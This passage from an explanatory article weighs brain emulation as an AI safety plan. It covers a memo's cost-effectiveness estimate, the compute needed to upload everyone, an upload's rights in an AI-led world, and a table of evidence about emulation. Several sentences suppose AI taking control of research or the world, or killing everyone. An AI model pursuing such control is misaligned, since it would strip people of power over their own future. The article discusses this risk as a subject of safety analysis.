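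The plan might still work if the world stopped AI development at a point where AI could help build emulations but could not yet take control, and if the halt lasted long enough to build them. A halt with a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month would have a 35% chance of lasting a year and a 4% chance of lasting three. To have an even chance of lasting three years, its monthly risk would have to be below 2%. No worldwide halt was in force in December 2026.

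The memo puts the chance that emulations would be useful for safety at 10%, and the chance that politics would then allow a halt also at 10%. It assumes that spending $100 million beforehand would raise the chance of emulations arriving before the halt collapsed by 0.3 percentage points, and that their arrival would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

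The memo concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, a three-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people equals 24,000 expected lives, at about $4,200 each. That would be good value by the standards of ordinary charity, so the memo's conclusion holds only if other work on AI safety is a better use of the money. The memo's inputs are all guesses, and if the chance of a halt were 1% instead of 10%, each life would cost $42,000.

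### Uploaded humans in a world led by AI

If AI comes first and goes well, it could later make uploading possible for everyone. Uploads would then arrive in a society that didn't need their work. Bostrom told Coda Story that he expects machines eventually to do every practical job better than people, who might remain as consumers of what the machines produce. He compared this to an automated Disneyland, which would still need children to enjoy it.

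Running one person as an upload would take 20,000 of today's chips. Running all eight billion living people would take 160 trillion, four million times the world's current stock. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach that number in 22 years. An advanced AI might make this possible sooner with better hardware, but somebody would still have to decide that uploads deserved so much of it.

Ruth could be a dependant, running for as long as a government, a charity or an AI system chose to pay. Someone who owned enough shares in AI companies could pay for herself, but would still rely on others to respect her property. To be a citizen, Ruth would need an enforceable claim to computing time, control over her own file, and some say in changing the rules. People would find it much easier to secure those rights while they still controlled the courts and the power supply.

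There might also be no uploads. AI could kill everyone, or the people and machines in charge could decide that reviving the dead was a poor use of chips. Many of the living might prefer better medicine to uploading. In that case, Ruth's brain could stay in storage even if the world were rich and peaceful and no one had anything against her.

### What would change people's minds

| Point of disagreement | Evidence for emulations first | Evidence against |
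|---|---|---|
| Whether emulations could arrive in time | A model of one mouse that remembers what that mouse learned | AI takes over most research before such a model exists |
| Whether partial research mainly helps AI | Several more complete brain maps, with no effect on AI methods | An AI company improves its models with a learning rule taken from a brain |
| Whether emulations would keep their values | Emulated animals that learn normally and keep their temperament for months | Small errors in the model that slowly change their temperament |
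| Whether owners and states would abuse copies | Chips that expert attackers repeatedly fail to break into | Thieves keep stealing valuable AI models |
| Whether a halt could last long enough | A treaty with inspections that holds for several years | Countries agree to a halt and secretly break it |

The earliest of these tests may come from Eon, which plans to emulate a mouse brain with 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). A virtual mouse that only walked and ate would prove little, for the same reasons as the virtual fly. Eon could instead teach a mouse a route through a maze before scanning its brain, then test whether the emulated mouse remembered the route and could learn a new one at a normal speed. If it did both by 2028, emulation would be much further along than most forecasts suggest. But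 a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and AI companies would have had two more years to improve their own systems.
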